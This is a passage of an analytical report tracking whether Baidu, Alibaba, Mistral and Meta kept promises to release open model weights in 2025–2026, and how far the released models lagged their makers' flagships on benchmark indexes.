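Baidu, a Chinese search company, said in a post on the messaging app WeChat, quoted by Deccan Herald (2025), that it would launch the Ernie 4.5 models gradually over the coming months and open-source them from 30 June. It had not yet released Ernie 4.5 when it made this promise. The word "from" would have allowed Baidu to publish one small model on 30 June and the rest much later.

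Baidu launched Ernie 4.5 as a closed product in mid-March, claiming that it beat OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at generating text, according to Fortune (2025). On 30 June it published ten versions with the code to run them, according to TMTPost's *Baidu Open-Sources Wenxin 4.5 Series Models* (Wenxin is Ernie's Chinese name). The largest has 424 billion parameters and the smallest 0.3 billion. TechNode (2025) gives the licence as Apache 2.0. Baidu met its promised date, releasing the models 136 days after the promise and about three and a half months after the March launch.

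Ernie 4.5 was no longer Baidu's newest product when the company open-sourced it. Baidu had already released "Turbo" versions of its models and cut its prices by 80%, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. This made Ernie 4.5 something like a former flagship, though it was much newer than Grok 2 was when xAI published it.

Baidu was the first of China's big technology firms to launch a rival to ChatGPT, but others had overtaken it. In January 2025 its chatbot had 13 million monthly users, compared with 33.7 million for DeepSeek's and 78.6 million for ByteDance's Doubao. Baidu's own figure of 430 million users, reported by Fortune, presumably counts everyone who had ever signed up. There was also a price war, and the day before Baidu promised to open Ernie 4.5, it announced that its chatbot would become free. It was giving up subscription income anyway, so publishing the weights cost it less than it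 would have a year earlier.

Robin Li, Baidu's chief executive, had long argued that closed models were the only viable path, according to RTHK's *Baidu to make latest Ernie AI model open-source* (2025). In the week of the promise, he told an audience in Dubai that if a company opens things up, "a lot of people will be curious enough to try it". This is a marketing argument, and a company that opens its models for that reason may stop once doing so no longer attracts users. Baidu's promise covered only the Ernie 4.5 series, although the company was already planning Ernie 5 for the second half of 2025.

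### Alibaba drops two models

Alibaba's Qwen team announced QwQ-Max-Preview, an early version of a reasoning model, on 24 February 2025. The team had built it on Qwen2.5-Max, a large general-purpose model that Alibaba kept closed. The team wrote on Qwen's blog that an "open-source launch of QwQ-Max and Qwen2.5-Max" was "planned soon" under the Apache 2.0 licence. It also promised an app and smaller reasoning models, such as QwQ-32B.

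QwQ-Max-Preview wrote the post itself, and the team left the model's reasoning in the published text. That reasoning lists the open-sourcing of QwQ-Max, the app and the smaller models as things the team had asked it to include, and mentions Qwen2.5-Max only as the underlying model. The model may therefore have added the promise to open Qwen2.5-Max on its own. But the team published that promise, and The Standard's *Alibaba releases early edition of newest AI model* reported a plan to open both models, so it is fair to hold Alibaba to both.

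Alibaba released the smaller model, QwQ-32B, under Apache 2.0 on 5 March, nine days after the post. Willison, in *QwQ-32B*, relayed the team's claim that it performed about as well as DeepSeek's R1, which has 21 times as many parameters. Most developers could run QwQ-32B far more easily than a Max-class model, which may be why there was no great outcry when the larger models did not appear.

Alibaba never released the weights of Qwen2.5-Max or QwQ-Max. The clearest evidence comes from August 2026, when it published the weights of a much later model, Qwen3.8. 凤凰网's *阿里正式开放Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B模型权重* (2026), a Chinese news site's report, describes this as the first time the weights of any Max-class Qwen had been open. That rules out an earlier release of Qwen2.5-Max, and also of QwQ-Max if it belongs to the same class, as its name and base model suggest.

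Alibaba launched its next generation of models, Qwen3, at the end of April 2025, about two months after the promise. Qwen3 models could switch between quick answers and step-by-step reasoning, which left little need for a separate QwQ line. The Qwen team doesn't appear to have explained what happened to the two Max models. Both promises are best classed as superseded, although Qwen3 only partly replaced the promised models, because Alibaba published many Qwen3 models but kept the largest, Qwen3-Max, closed.

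Alibaba was in a stronger position than Baidu because developers around the world already used its smaller open models and it could sell the Max models through its cloud business. Opening its largest models would have brought it relatively little extra attention and given its cloud competitors a product to resell. This explanation for keeping them closed is inferred from Alibaba's position, and the company has not given it as a reason.

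### Mistral's hint

On 7 May 2025 Mistral launched Medium 3, a closed model, though business customers could run it on their own machines. At the bottom of the announcement, Mistral wrote that it was "no secret" that it was working on something "large" over the next few weeks, and that it was excited to "'open' up what's to come", followed by a smiley (Willison, 2025).

In the note, Mistral expressed a hope but named no model and gave no release date. Read literally, "over the next few weeks" describes when the company would be working, though readers naturally took it to mean that an open Mistral Large would arrive within weeks.

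Mistral released several more specialised models that summer, including Devstral for programming and Voxtral for speech, but the list of announcements on its site has no new Large model until 2 December, 209 days after the hint. If the note counts as a promise, the wait ratio is 5 if "a few weeks" means six weeks and 10 if it means three.

According to Mistral (2025), Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and was the company's most capable model to date. Mistral published both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions on the day Large 3 went on sale, so people who had waited since May got a current flagship. Both versions are under the Apache 2.0 license, which imposes almost no legal restrictions.

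Mistral doesn't appear to have explained the delay, but the likely reason is that the model wasn't finished. In its May note, the company said only that it was working on the model, and it trained Large 3 from scratch with a design it had not used for a major model since the Mixtral series.

The December announcement contained another loose promise, that a reasoning version of Large 3 was "coming soon". No such version appears in Mistral's list of announcements up to late August 2026. In April 2026 the company launched Medium 3.5, which combined chat, reasoning and programming in one model, so Mistral had probably dropped the idea by then.

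In May 2025 Mistral was Europe's only major developer competing with American and Chinese companies on large language models, as The Decoder noted. It focused on businesses that wanted to run AI on their own premises or in a private cloud. These customers also pay for hosting, support and custom training, so Mistral could publish a model's weights and still earn money from it. But it kept Medium 3 closed, which suggests it did not think this would work for every model.

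### Their largest models in 2026

Alibaba continued to keep its largest models closed well into 2026. It offered Qwen 3.6-Max and 3.7-Max only through its API, according to *Qwen 3.8* (2026), a page of notes on the model. On 3 August 2026 it launched Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and said it would publish the weights the following week (于, *阿里Qwen3.8-Max模型发布*, 2026). It did so on 12 August. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* (DeepLearning.AI) calls the release a strategic shift.

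Mistral similarly opened a preview of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, on 6 October and promised in its announcement to release the weights "by the end of the month". *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company also gave a more exact date, 27 October. Mistral published the weights on 29 October, two days before the deadline in its announcement but two days after the date reported in the press.

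Mistral used the three weeks between the preview of Large 4 and the release of its weights to keep training the model and to have security firms and government authorities attack a version with fewer safeguards. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, rose from 28% to 41% in that time.

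Mistral now promotes its open models on the grounds that access to them cannot be revoked. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) describes how a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, said that customers in regulated industries worry most about losing access in this way, and that nobody can cut off a model whose weights are public. Having made this argument to customers, Mistral would find it awkward to close its best model again.

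The licences have become more restrictive. In February 2025 Alibaba promised Apache 2.0 for its Max models, but Qwen's download page lists Qwen3.8 under a custom licence. The page also describes the files as a text model, while Alibaba's paid product also accepts images, so the public may have received somewhat less than paying customers get. With Medium 3.5, Mistral moved from Apache 2.0 to a modified version of the permissive MIT licence. The Decoder's *Mistral's new flagship Medium 3.5 folds chat, reasoning, and code into one* reports that this licence makes exceptions for companies with high revenue. Mistral also planned a custom licence for Large 4. Both companies now publish larger models than they did in 2025, but on terms that protect more of their business.

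### A date, a name and a successor

Baidu promised to open-source a named series by a specific date, before its next major version was due. If it had only said "soon", it could have delayed the release until Ernie 5 was ready and then never released the older model. Because it had set a date, doing this would have meant publicly missing a deadline.

Alibaba's promise shows that naming a model means little without a release date. Qwen3 came out about two months later, before anyone could say the two Max models were late, and after that few people had a reason to ask for them. If the team had promised to release the Max models by the end of March, it would have had to publish them or visibly break its word about four weeks before Qwen3 came out.

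Mistral's hint, by contrast, gave a rough time but named no model. A newer model therefore could not replace the promised one, and Large 3 can loosely count as fulfilling the hint. If Mistral had promised Large 3 by name for the end of June, its release would have been 155 days late.

The 2026 releases give some support to the idea that the form of a promise matters, because Alibaba and Mistral both kept their promises much better once they named a model and a time. But, as with Grok-1, both models already existed and the deadlines were close, so the companies may have set dates they knew they could meet. This explanation fits Baidu's promise less well, since Baidu chose its date a month before Ernie 4.5 went on sale, but Baidu also had the most to gain from being open.

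## Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Spark Open, 2025 to 2026

In April 2025 Meta still published its best finished models on the day it launched them. A year later it launched its new flagship, Muse Spark, as a closed product. In August 2026 it promised that within weeks it would publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, apparently its strongest model at the time. It published them in October, after launching two stronger generations.

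| Launch | Model | What happened to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | Published the same day |
| Previewed 5 April 2025 | Llama 4 Behemoth | Never published |
| 8 April 2026 | Muse Spark | Closed |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| August 2026 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Altered version published on 15 October |
| 10 August 2026 | Muse Glimmer | Published the same day |
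| 2 September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed, with no decision at launch about publishing them |
| 12 October 2026 | Muse Wonder and Wonder Full | Closed |

### Llama 4 and the missing Behemoth

Scout and Maverick are mixture-of-experts models. Each uses 17 billion parameters per token, out of 109 billion in Scout and about 400 billion in Maverick. In the same announcement, Meta previewed a third model, Behemoth, which it had used to train Maverick by distillation. Behemoth had nearly two trillion parameters, 288 billion of them used per token. Meta claimed that Behemoth already beat GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on several science and mathematics tests, but said it wasn't releasing the model yet because training was unfinished.

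Developers were disappointed with the two models they could download. Meta had advertised Maverick's second place on the comparison site Arena, but had entered an "experimental" version tuned for conversation. The published version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it. DeepLearning.AI's *Life After Llama* recounts that critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark answers. Meta denied this.

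Meta never announced a release date for Behemoth, but its internal targets leaked. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that Meta had first aimed for April, to coincide with its developer conference, then for June, and had since postponed the model until autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve it, and some staff doubted it was enough of an advance to justify a release. In July the New York Times reported that Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests. Leaders of Meta's new AI lab were discussing whether to abandon it and build a closed model.

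Meta never published Behemoth. *Life After Llama* describes Muse Spark as Meta's first new model since it reorganised its AI labs in mid-2025, which rules out a release in between, and by then the Muse line had replaced Llama. "Not yet" was a weaker commitment than a dated promise, but it implied that Meta would release Behemoth once it was finished. Like the 34-billion-parameter Llama 2, Behemoth is best labelled "superseded", though the reported problem this time was weak performance rather than a lack of safety testing.

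### What Zuckerberg said in July 2025

On 30 July 2025, Mark Zuckerberg published a short essay on "personal superintelligence", his name for a very capable AI that would help each person pursue their own goals. He wrote that Meta wanted to share the benefits widely but would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, because superintelligence would raise new safety concerns. Many readers saw this as a retreat from his 2024 essay, where he argued that Llama needed to stay open from one generation to the next.

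He disputed this on a call with investors the same day. He said Meta's thinking had not changed much, because it had never opened everything, and that he expected it to keep sharing leading open models. That is consistent with his refusal in April 2024 to commit to publishing every model. But he also gave investors a reason, absent from the essay, for not publishing some models. They were becoming so large that few outsiders could run them, and he wondered whether publishing one would mainly help Meta's competitors.

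Size alone can't explain the change, because Meta had published the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which few people could run either. In 2024 Zuckerberg had argued that Meta gave away little by being open when its rivals had competitive models, but a year later he was treating help to those rivals as a drawback.

Meta was also spending much more to catch up. In June 2025 it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, as chief AI officer. It then recruited researchers with pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*. Rivals would benefit directly if Meta gave away what those researchers built.

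### Muse Spark arrives as a closed product

Meta launched Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 through its own website and app, and gave only selected partners API access, in a private preview. Fortune (2026) considered Muse Spark even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals, which customers could build on. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* calls it Meta's first AI model without open weights. This overlooks Behemoth and the unpublished Llama 2, though Meta had never launched either as a product.

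The new model was competitive. Meta reported that it scored 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, a difficult set of health questions from OpenAI, against 40.1% for GPT-5.4, and narrowly beat Claude Opus 4.6 on a web research test. The Decoder reported that independent testing also showed Meta closing the gap with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

Meta said in a blog post that it hoped to open-source future versions, Fortune reported. It gave no date, and the statement did not cover the model it had just launched. Developers who had built projects on Llama were understandably worried, because they had Llama 4 but no firm commitment to a successor.

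In July 2026 Meta released Muse Spark 1.1 and competed on price. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Meta Sparks A Price War*, only one model of similar ability, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, cost less to run. Zuckerberg described other labs' pricing as "very extreme" and their margins as very high. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it can sell AI cheaply for longer than a company that depends on API fees and subscriptions.

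Open weights also push prices down, because any hosting company can run the model and compete on price. Meta undercut OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Spark 1.1 without releasing its weights, so it no longer needed open weights for that purpose, although they would still lower prices further.

### Muse Glimmer and a promise for "the next few weeks"

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from Muse Spark. Meta designed it to run on people's own machines as an agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. On its developer site, Meta argues for running such agents locally because they need deep access to personal information to manage someone's schedule, draft their replies and organise their files. Meta released Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which is more permissive than any Llama licence. It allows others to republish the model under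 a different name, and one user has done so as *Optime 30B*, whose Hugging Face page still carries Meta's model card for Glimmer.

Meta built Glimmer for open release, much as Google does with Gemma. Meta's promise that day to publish Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks" was bolder, because that model was new in August and seems to have been the strongest model Meta was selling.

Zuckerberg explained the decision in an essay of about 6,500 words. According to Fortune, he argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI and that American open models were needed to challenge those from DeepSeek and Moonshot. He also asked the US government to support American open models. Ars Technica interpreted this as an effort to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied Washington for help against rivals that distil their models on a large scale.

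Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 23 days later, replacing Muse Spark 1.2 as its flagship. *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta still planned to publish version 1.2 but had not decided whether to publish 1.3. Wang called version 1.3 competitive with Claude Fable 5.1, better than GPT-5.6 Sol at coding, and ahead of any current Chinese model.

### What Meta published in October

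Muse Spark Open, which Meta published on 15 October, is a modified version of Muse Spark 1.2. Meta doesn't give the version number in the text of its post, but the file name of the post's preview image includes "muse-spark-1-2-open-weights". Writing for PyTorch, Meta's engineers explained that the model builds on the August release of Muse Spark, with additional safety training to make it harder to misuse when it runs without the filters in Meta's hosted product. Its weights therefore differ from the ones Meta's API customers had been using.

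With Muse Spark Open, Meta published the model it had promised in August, before version 1.3 existed, but some of the press missed the connection. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) presents it as a new model. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, wrote that Meta had answered the open question about version 1.3 "with a different model instead", though Meta had left that question unanswered.

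The extra safety training is a small and sensible departure from "the weights for Muse Spark 1.2". People got the size and abilities they had been led to expect, so it would be harsh to say that Meta only partly kept the promise. But Meta kept it late, because 66 days is longer than "a few weeks" even on a generous reading.

By then, Meta's flagship was Muse Wonder. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), published on 12 October, introduced Wonder and the stronger Wonder Full as the company's most capable models. Between the promise and the release, Muse Spark 1.2 had fallen from first to third in Meta's range, counting the two Wonder models as one.

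Muse Spark Open is about twice the size of Llama 4 Maverick. It has 816 billion parameters, of which it uses 42 billion, or 5%, for each token, and it can take in up to a million tokens at once. Meta says it can run on two Apple Mac Studio computers with M5 Ultra chips. Together these have 1,024 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights at one byte per parameter but not at the usual two. At one byte, the computers have to read about 42 gigabytes for each token. Each chip can read 1,200 gigabytes per second, so if the computers took turns, they could produce at most about 29 tokens per second, which is fast enough for one person to use comfortably. Being able to run the model on two Mac Studios partly addresses Zuckerberg's 2025 doubt about publishing models that are too large for others to run, although few individuals own two such computers.

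Most users will probably get the model from a hosting company that offered it on the first day, such as Together AI, Fireworks AI or Groq. Those companies and their customers have to check the new Muse Model License, which has "limited commercial terms" and which Meta said would let "many developers" use the model for free. Some commercial users therefore need to pay or ask for permission. Meta released its small model, Glimmer, under a permissive licence without such limits, but kept more control over the model that competes with its paid products.

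### Why the release took more than two months

Meta did not explain the wait in its release post. The most likely cause is the extra safety training, since Meta had to retrain the model, test it again and check the results against its internal safety framework. Meta reported that the model met the framework's thresholds for release, but it had not yet published the full evaluation report. A few weeks earlier, Meta had held back the highest reasoning setting of a closed model, Muse Spark 1.3, until it finished more safety testing (*Introducing Muse Spark 1.3*, 2026).

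Meta also worked on the software, writing optimised code for several brands of processor and making sure the model ran on the programs that developers commonly use. It worked with Apple too, and Zuckerberg advertised that the model ran well on "new Mac Studios", so the launch of those computers may have influenced the release date.

Meta may also have had a commercial motive for waiting until October. According to PyTorch, Muse Spark Open has the same base model as Muse Spark 1.3, so the two differ only in their later training. If Meta had published it in September, competitors could have studied and retrained the base model of its flagship at the time. Wonder has a larger and stronger base model, so by 15 October the release no longer exposed the base model of Meta's best product. The release came three days after the Wonder launch, which fits this explanation, but nobody at Meta has confirmed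 it. Meta had presumably accepted some risk of exposing its best base model already, because it made the promise when Muse Spark 1.2 was the best model it sold.

### Meta's reasons for opening and closing its models

Wang said on the day of the release that Meta would now generally not open-source its most powerful models, "because of both safety and capabilities", though it intended to keep releasing good open ones. Constantin, who quotes him from Bloomberg, sees this as close to the opposite of what Zuckerberg had told the Sources podcast five weeks earlier, when he called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and then not release them. The contrast is weaker if Zuckerberg meant that those companies kept such models to themselves, because Meta lets anyone pay to use Wonder even though it hasn't released the weights.

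Safety matters for a model whose safeguards people can remove. On the day of the release, Meta added the model to TorchTitan, its training software, so that developers could retrain it. The additional safety training therefore protects mostly against people who use the files unchanged. But Wang's rule depends on a model's rank in Meta's range, not on how dangerous it is. When Meta launches a successor to Wonder, Wonder will no longer be one of its most powerful models, but it will be no safer. Meta could reply that publishing Wonder will add less risk once other companies have released similar models, as OpenAI argued for gpt-oss, but that argument appears in neither Wang's statement nor the release post.

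Competition from China explains Meta's return to open weights better than it explains Meta's earlier move away from them. Alibaba announced on 3 August that it would publish its largest model, and Meta made its own promise a week later. Wang said that most of the world's AI will run on open models and that these should be American. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that he also expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and would welcome that. However, Chinese companies already led in open models in April 2026, when Meta launched Muse Spark as a closed product.

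Meta also didn't do all it could to overtake China's open models. Mousicos (2026), in *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open, and Challenges China*, reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark Open a score of 39, ahead of several Western open models but behind two Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.5. By then, Meta had been selling Muse Spark 1.3 for six weeks, and Wang rated that model above every Chinese one. Meta could have published it instead if its main aim had been to beat China's open models. Meta seems to want the leading American open model, but only if it doesn't have to give up the product it is selling.

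The cost of a model gives Meta reasons both to publish its weights and to withhold them. Meta trained Wonder at Prometheus, a data centre that draws about a gigawatt of power, and now sells access to the model. The more Meta spends on a model, the more it could save from outsiders' improvements, a benefit Zuckerberg stressed in 2024, but the more it also gives competitors by publishing the weights. Once most paying customers have moved to a stronger model, publishing the older one helps competitors less, and Meta loses little by doing so.

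European law is a weaker explanation. The EU's AI Act exempts free and open models from some documentation duties, and Constantin and Kitson both link Meta's split between open and closed models to this rule. But the exemption doesn't cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. A common estimate of training calculations is six times the number of parameters used per token times the number of training tokens. By that formula, Muse Spark Open would reach the threshold at about 40 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta reported using for the much smaller Llama 4 Scout. The commercial limits in its licence may disqualify it anyway. Glimmer is more likely to benefit because it is small and has an Apache licence.

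Meta's commercial position explains most of this sequence. In 2024 it had no AI models to sell and lost little by giving Llama away. Llama 4 then drew little admiration and didn't give Meta a technical lead. Meta rebuilt its lab at great expense, and when Muse Spark came close to the best models, it had a product worth protecting. By August 2026 it also had a reason to win back developers who were turning to Chinese models, and a stronger model was nearly ready to replace the one it promised them. This fits the reasoning Zuckerberg gave in 2024, that Meta would be open as long as openness helped Meta. That reasoning doesn't fully explain why he promised a current flagship when he could have waited three weeks and promised a former one.

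Muse Spark 1.3 is the obvious next candidate for open release, because it is no longer Meta's most powerful model and developers already have its foundation. In September, Meta had not decided whether to release it, and it does not appear to have promised to since. Wang's use of "generally" leaves Meta free to publish even Wonder. His stated intention to keep releasing good open models is a hope, and Meta could fulfill it with another model like Glimmer.

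## How far the released models trailed their makers' best

How outdated a release looks depends on whether the gap is measured by the model's age, the number of newer flagships or test scores. When xAI published Grok 2.5 in August 2025, the model was about a year old, and xAI had launched two newer flagships, the latest of which scored far higher on tests. Meta published Muse Spark Open ten weeks after it first sold the model, but Meta had also launched two newer flagships by then.

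### Three measures and two indexes

The lag in months is the easiest figure to check because it needs only two dates. It is a poor guide to ability, since a developer may improve its models a lot or very little in a year. The number of newer flagships on sale shows how often the maker has released a successor, but counts minor updates and major advances equally. The difference in test scores between the released model and the maker's flagship on the same day is closest to what users would notice, but it is meaningful only if someone has tested both models the same way.

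Two organisations publish suitable scores. One is Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model together, so the index can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, so 20 points represent roughly 14 months of progress among the best models.

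Artificial Analysis scores each model by averaging its results on a fixed set of tests. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking* lists nine in the current version, covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. The company replaces tests as models master them, which changes every model's score. The first Muse Spark scored 52 at launch, according to Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026). OODA Loop's later brief, *Muse Spark 1.2*, put the same model at 43, and Artificial Analysis now estimates 31.

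Subtracting scores from different versions of the Intelligence Index can give absurd results. Muse Spark 1.3 scored 62 in September 2026 (24/7 Wall St., *Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 Scores 62 on Intelligence Index, Sits Third Overall*, 2026), but Artificial Analysis has also listed it at 37. That is below the 39 that Muse Spark Open, which is based on an older model, received in October.

The table uses Epoch AI's scores where they exist. For Meta, it uses the scores Artificial Analysis gave Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3 in August and September. The score for 1.2 comes from Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* (2026).

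| Released model | Lag | Newer flagships on sale | Its score | Maker's flagship that day | Gap | Source of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | About 4 months | 0 | None | Grok-1, chat version: none | Unknown | – |
| Grok 2.5 | 12.3 months | 2 | 130.8 | Grok 4: 147.4 | 16.6 | Epoch AI |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0 | Purpose-built | 140.8 | o3-pro: 148.1 | 7.3 | Epoch AI |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0 | Purpose-built | None | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 156.6 | Unknown | Epoch AI |
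| Gemma 3 27B, for comparison | 0 | Purpose-built | 131.1 | Gemini 2.0 Pro: 135.8 | 4.6 | Epoch AI |
| Muse Spark Open | 2.3 months | 2 | 57, as Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Wonder; 62 for Muse Spark 1.3 | More than 5 | Artificial Analysis, 24/7 Wall St. |

The lag for Muse Spark Open is measured from 5 August 2026, the date on the Artificial Analysis (2026) page for Muse Spark 1.2. The five-point gap is approximate, because OODA Loop reports a score of 54 for that model, apparently from an earlier version of the index. The gap to Wonder is probably larger, since Meta calls Wonder its most capable model.

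Epoch AI lists Gemma 4 31B without a score. If it was no better than Kimi K2.5, the highest-scoring open model in Epoch AI's data at the time, it trailed Gemini 3.1 Pro by at least 8.4 points.

Muse Glimmer also had a lag of zero, but Artificial Analysis scored it 35, against 57 for Muse Spark 1.2. That 22-point gap is more than four times the gap between Muse Spark 1.2 and 1.3, apparently on the same version of the index.

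### Grok 2.5 by each measure

xAI launched Grok 2 on 13 August 2024 and published the weights on 23 August 2025, a lag of 375 days. Epoch AI's score, however, belongs to an update that xAI released on 12 December 2024. If the published files contain that update, they were only 8.3 months old. The longer figure follows this report's definition of lag, and the shorter one describes the age of what people downloaded.

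By August 2025 xAI had launched Grok 3 and Grok 4. The three models are almost evenly spaced on Epoch AI's index, at 130.8, 139.2 and 147.4. That is partly luck, because xAI could easily have made a smaller update in the roughly five months between the two launches.

A small change in release date can affect the measures very differently. If xAI had published the model on 8 July 2025, the day before Grok 4 came out, the lag would have been 10.8 months, with one newer flagship and a gap of 8.3 points. Waiting another 46 days made the lag only 14% longer but doubled both the number of newer flagships and the score gap with xAI's paid product.

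Epoch AI's scores put Grok 2.5 slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which led models from all developers until OpenAI launched o1-preview on 12 September 2024. By that measure, Grok 2.5 was a little over 11 months behind the frontier when it was published, close to the time that had passed since its launch.

Artificial Analysis' index is less useful for models this old. Design for Online's *Grok 2 (Dec ’24)* lists Grok 2 at 13.9 in April 2026, and Dataconomy lists Grok-1 at 12 without stating the index version. If the versions match, less than two points separate models from different generations. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains that the index uses today's hard tests, so old models all score low and their order is unreliable.

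### The gap between the best open and closed models

A former flagship also has to compete with models that other companies publish. Epoch AI has estimated how far the best open-weight model trails the best model of any kind. For its 2026 estimate, it worked through every day from 1 January to 28 May:

1. It found the open-weight model with the highest score available that day.
2. It looked back for the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that open model.
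3. It counted the days between the two dates, then averaged the results over the whole period.

To decide whether one model was significantly better than another, Epoch AI repeatedly drew random samples from its benchmark results and recalculated all the scores. It counted an open model as having caught up if the model beat the older leader in at least 5% of the samples. This generous test gives an average gap of four months, which grows to six if the open model must have the higher score outright.

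Under the stricter version, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind on its release day. Moonshot published it on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.6. The first closed model to exceed that score was Gemini 3 Pro, launched on 18 November 2025.

Epoch AI also found an average score gap of 8 points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11). In October 2025, it had estimated an average gap of three months and about 7 points, based on data since January 2023. The newer estimate is slightly larger but covers only five months, so it is weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

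The only government figure here is for cyber capabilities, the skills a model needs to find and exploit security flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). Epoch AI's overall average is four months, the low end of that range. Its *Open-weight models* gives six to seven months for cyber in October 2026, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly. The overall average therefore understates the gap in some areas, and a buyer who needs a model for security work can expect open models to be more than four months behind.

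### What the older models still offered

If open models take four to six months to match a leading closed model, a company that waits longer than that to publish its old flagship will usually be offering something worse than people can already download. Grok 2.5 was well past that point. DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 133.1 points on Epoch AI's index, came out two weeks after xAI's December update. By the time xAI published the weights, people had much better choices:

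| Open-weight model available in August 2025 | Released | Epoch AI score | Lead over Grok 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, July reasoning version | July 2025 | 145.8 | 15.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May version | May 2025 | 142.2 | 11.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 140.8 | 10.0 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 140.6 | 9.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 131.1 | 0.3 |

The Qwen model led by 15 points with fewer parameters than Grok 2.5, and Gemma 3 matched Grok 2.5 with a tenth as many. Microsoft's open model Phi-4 also matched it, with about 3% as much training compute by Epoch AI's estimate. OODA Loop's *xAI gave us early access to Grok 4* reports Artificial Analysis scores from July 2025 of 73 for Grok 4 and 68 for the May version of DeepSeek-R1. The best free models scored much closer to Grok 4, xAI's paid flagship, than to Grok 2.5, which xAI was about to release.

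Grok 2.5 therefore offered very little to someone choosing a model for work, though it could still interest researchers who wanted to study how xAI builds its models. Its low download figures are consistent with this limited appeal. According to Epoch AI's *Grok-2 (Dec 2024)*, the model ranked fourth of 85 when xAI launched the December version, but has since fallen to 164th of 248.

Grok 3 would also trail existing open models if xAI released it now. Epoch AI's *Grok 3* puts Grok 3 at 138 points and the best model it tracks at 173. DeepSeek-R1, published a month before Grok 3 launched, scores slightly higher than Grok 3. If xAI had published Grok 3 on 23 February 2026, it would have trailed Kimi K2.5 by 9 points and xAI's own Grok 4.20 by 15. Open models have improved since then, and Epoch AI gives GLM-5.2, from June 2026, 152.7 points. A release now would satisfy people who want that particular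 model but add almost nothing to what open models can do.

A low rank matters less for a model that needs less compute to run. The Qwen model was 5 points ahead of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, but it has twice as many parameters and uses more than four times as many per token. Gemma's users also accept a lower rank for a model that needs less compute. The billion downloads Google reported cover every version of Gemma, so the figure doesn't measure how many people use the latest one.

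Muse Spark Open had a much shorter lag than Grok 2.5, but it still trailed Kimi K3 and other Chinese models. 凤凰网's *刚刚，美国最强开源模型发布！放中国只能排第七？* (2026) reports 46 points for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, 45 for GLM-5.3 and 41 for the newly released Ling-3.1-flash, against 39 for Meta's model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, before Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, so Meta would probably not have taken first place even if it had published Muse Spark 1.2 on its launch day.

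Large models also face competition from much smaller ones. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, was astonished that a 27-billion-parameter open model came within a point of two Chinese models with 753 billion and 1.7 trillion parameters. The small model also scored only five points below Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 that month. Someone with a good laptop could therefore run a model fairly close to Muse Spark 1.2, which has 816 billion parameters, two months before Meta published it.

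Muse Spark Open offered more to people who wanted an American model. Lambert (2026) estimates in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without it and Beam, the first model from the American company Reflection, more than 20 Chinese open models would have been better than the best Western one. Lambert thinks the two releases roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models, and moved the American ones from largely irrelevant for demanding users to "behind but relevant". But eight days after Meta's release, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Artificial Analysis ranked fourth among all models and expected to lead the open ones.

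### Why the true distance is probably larger

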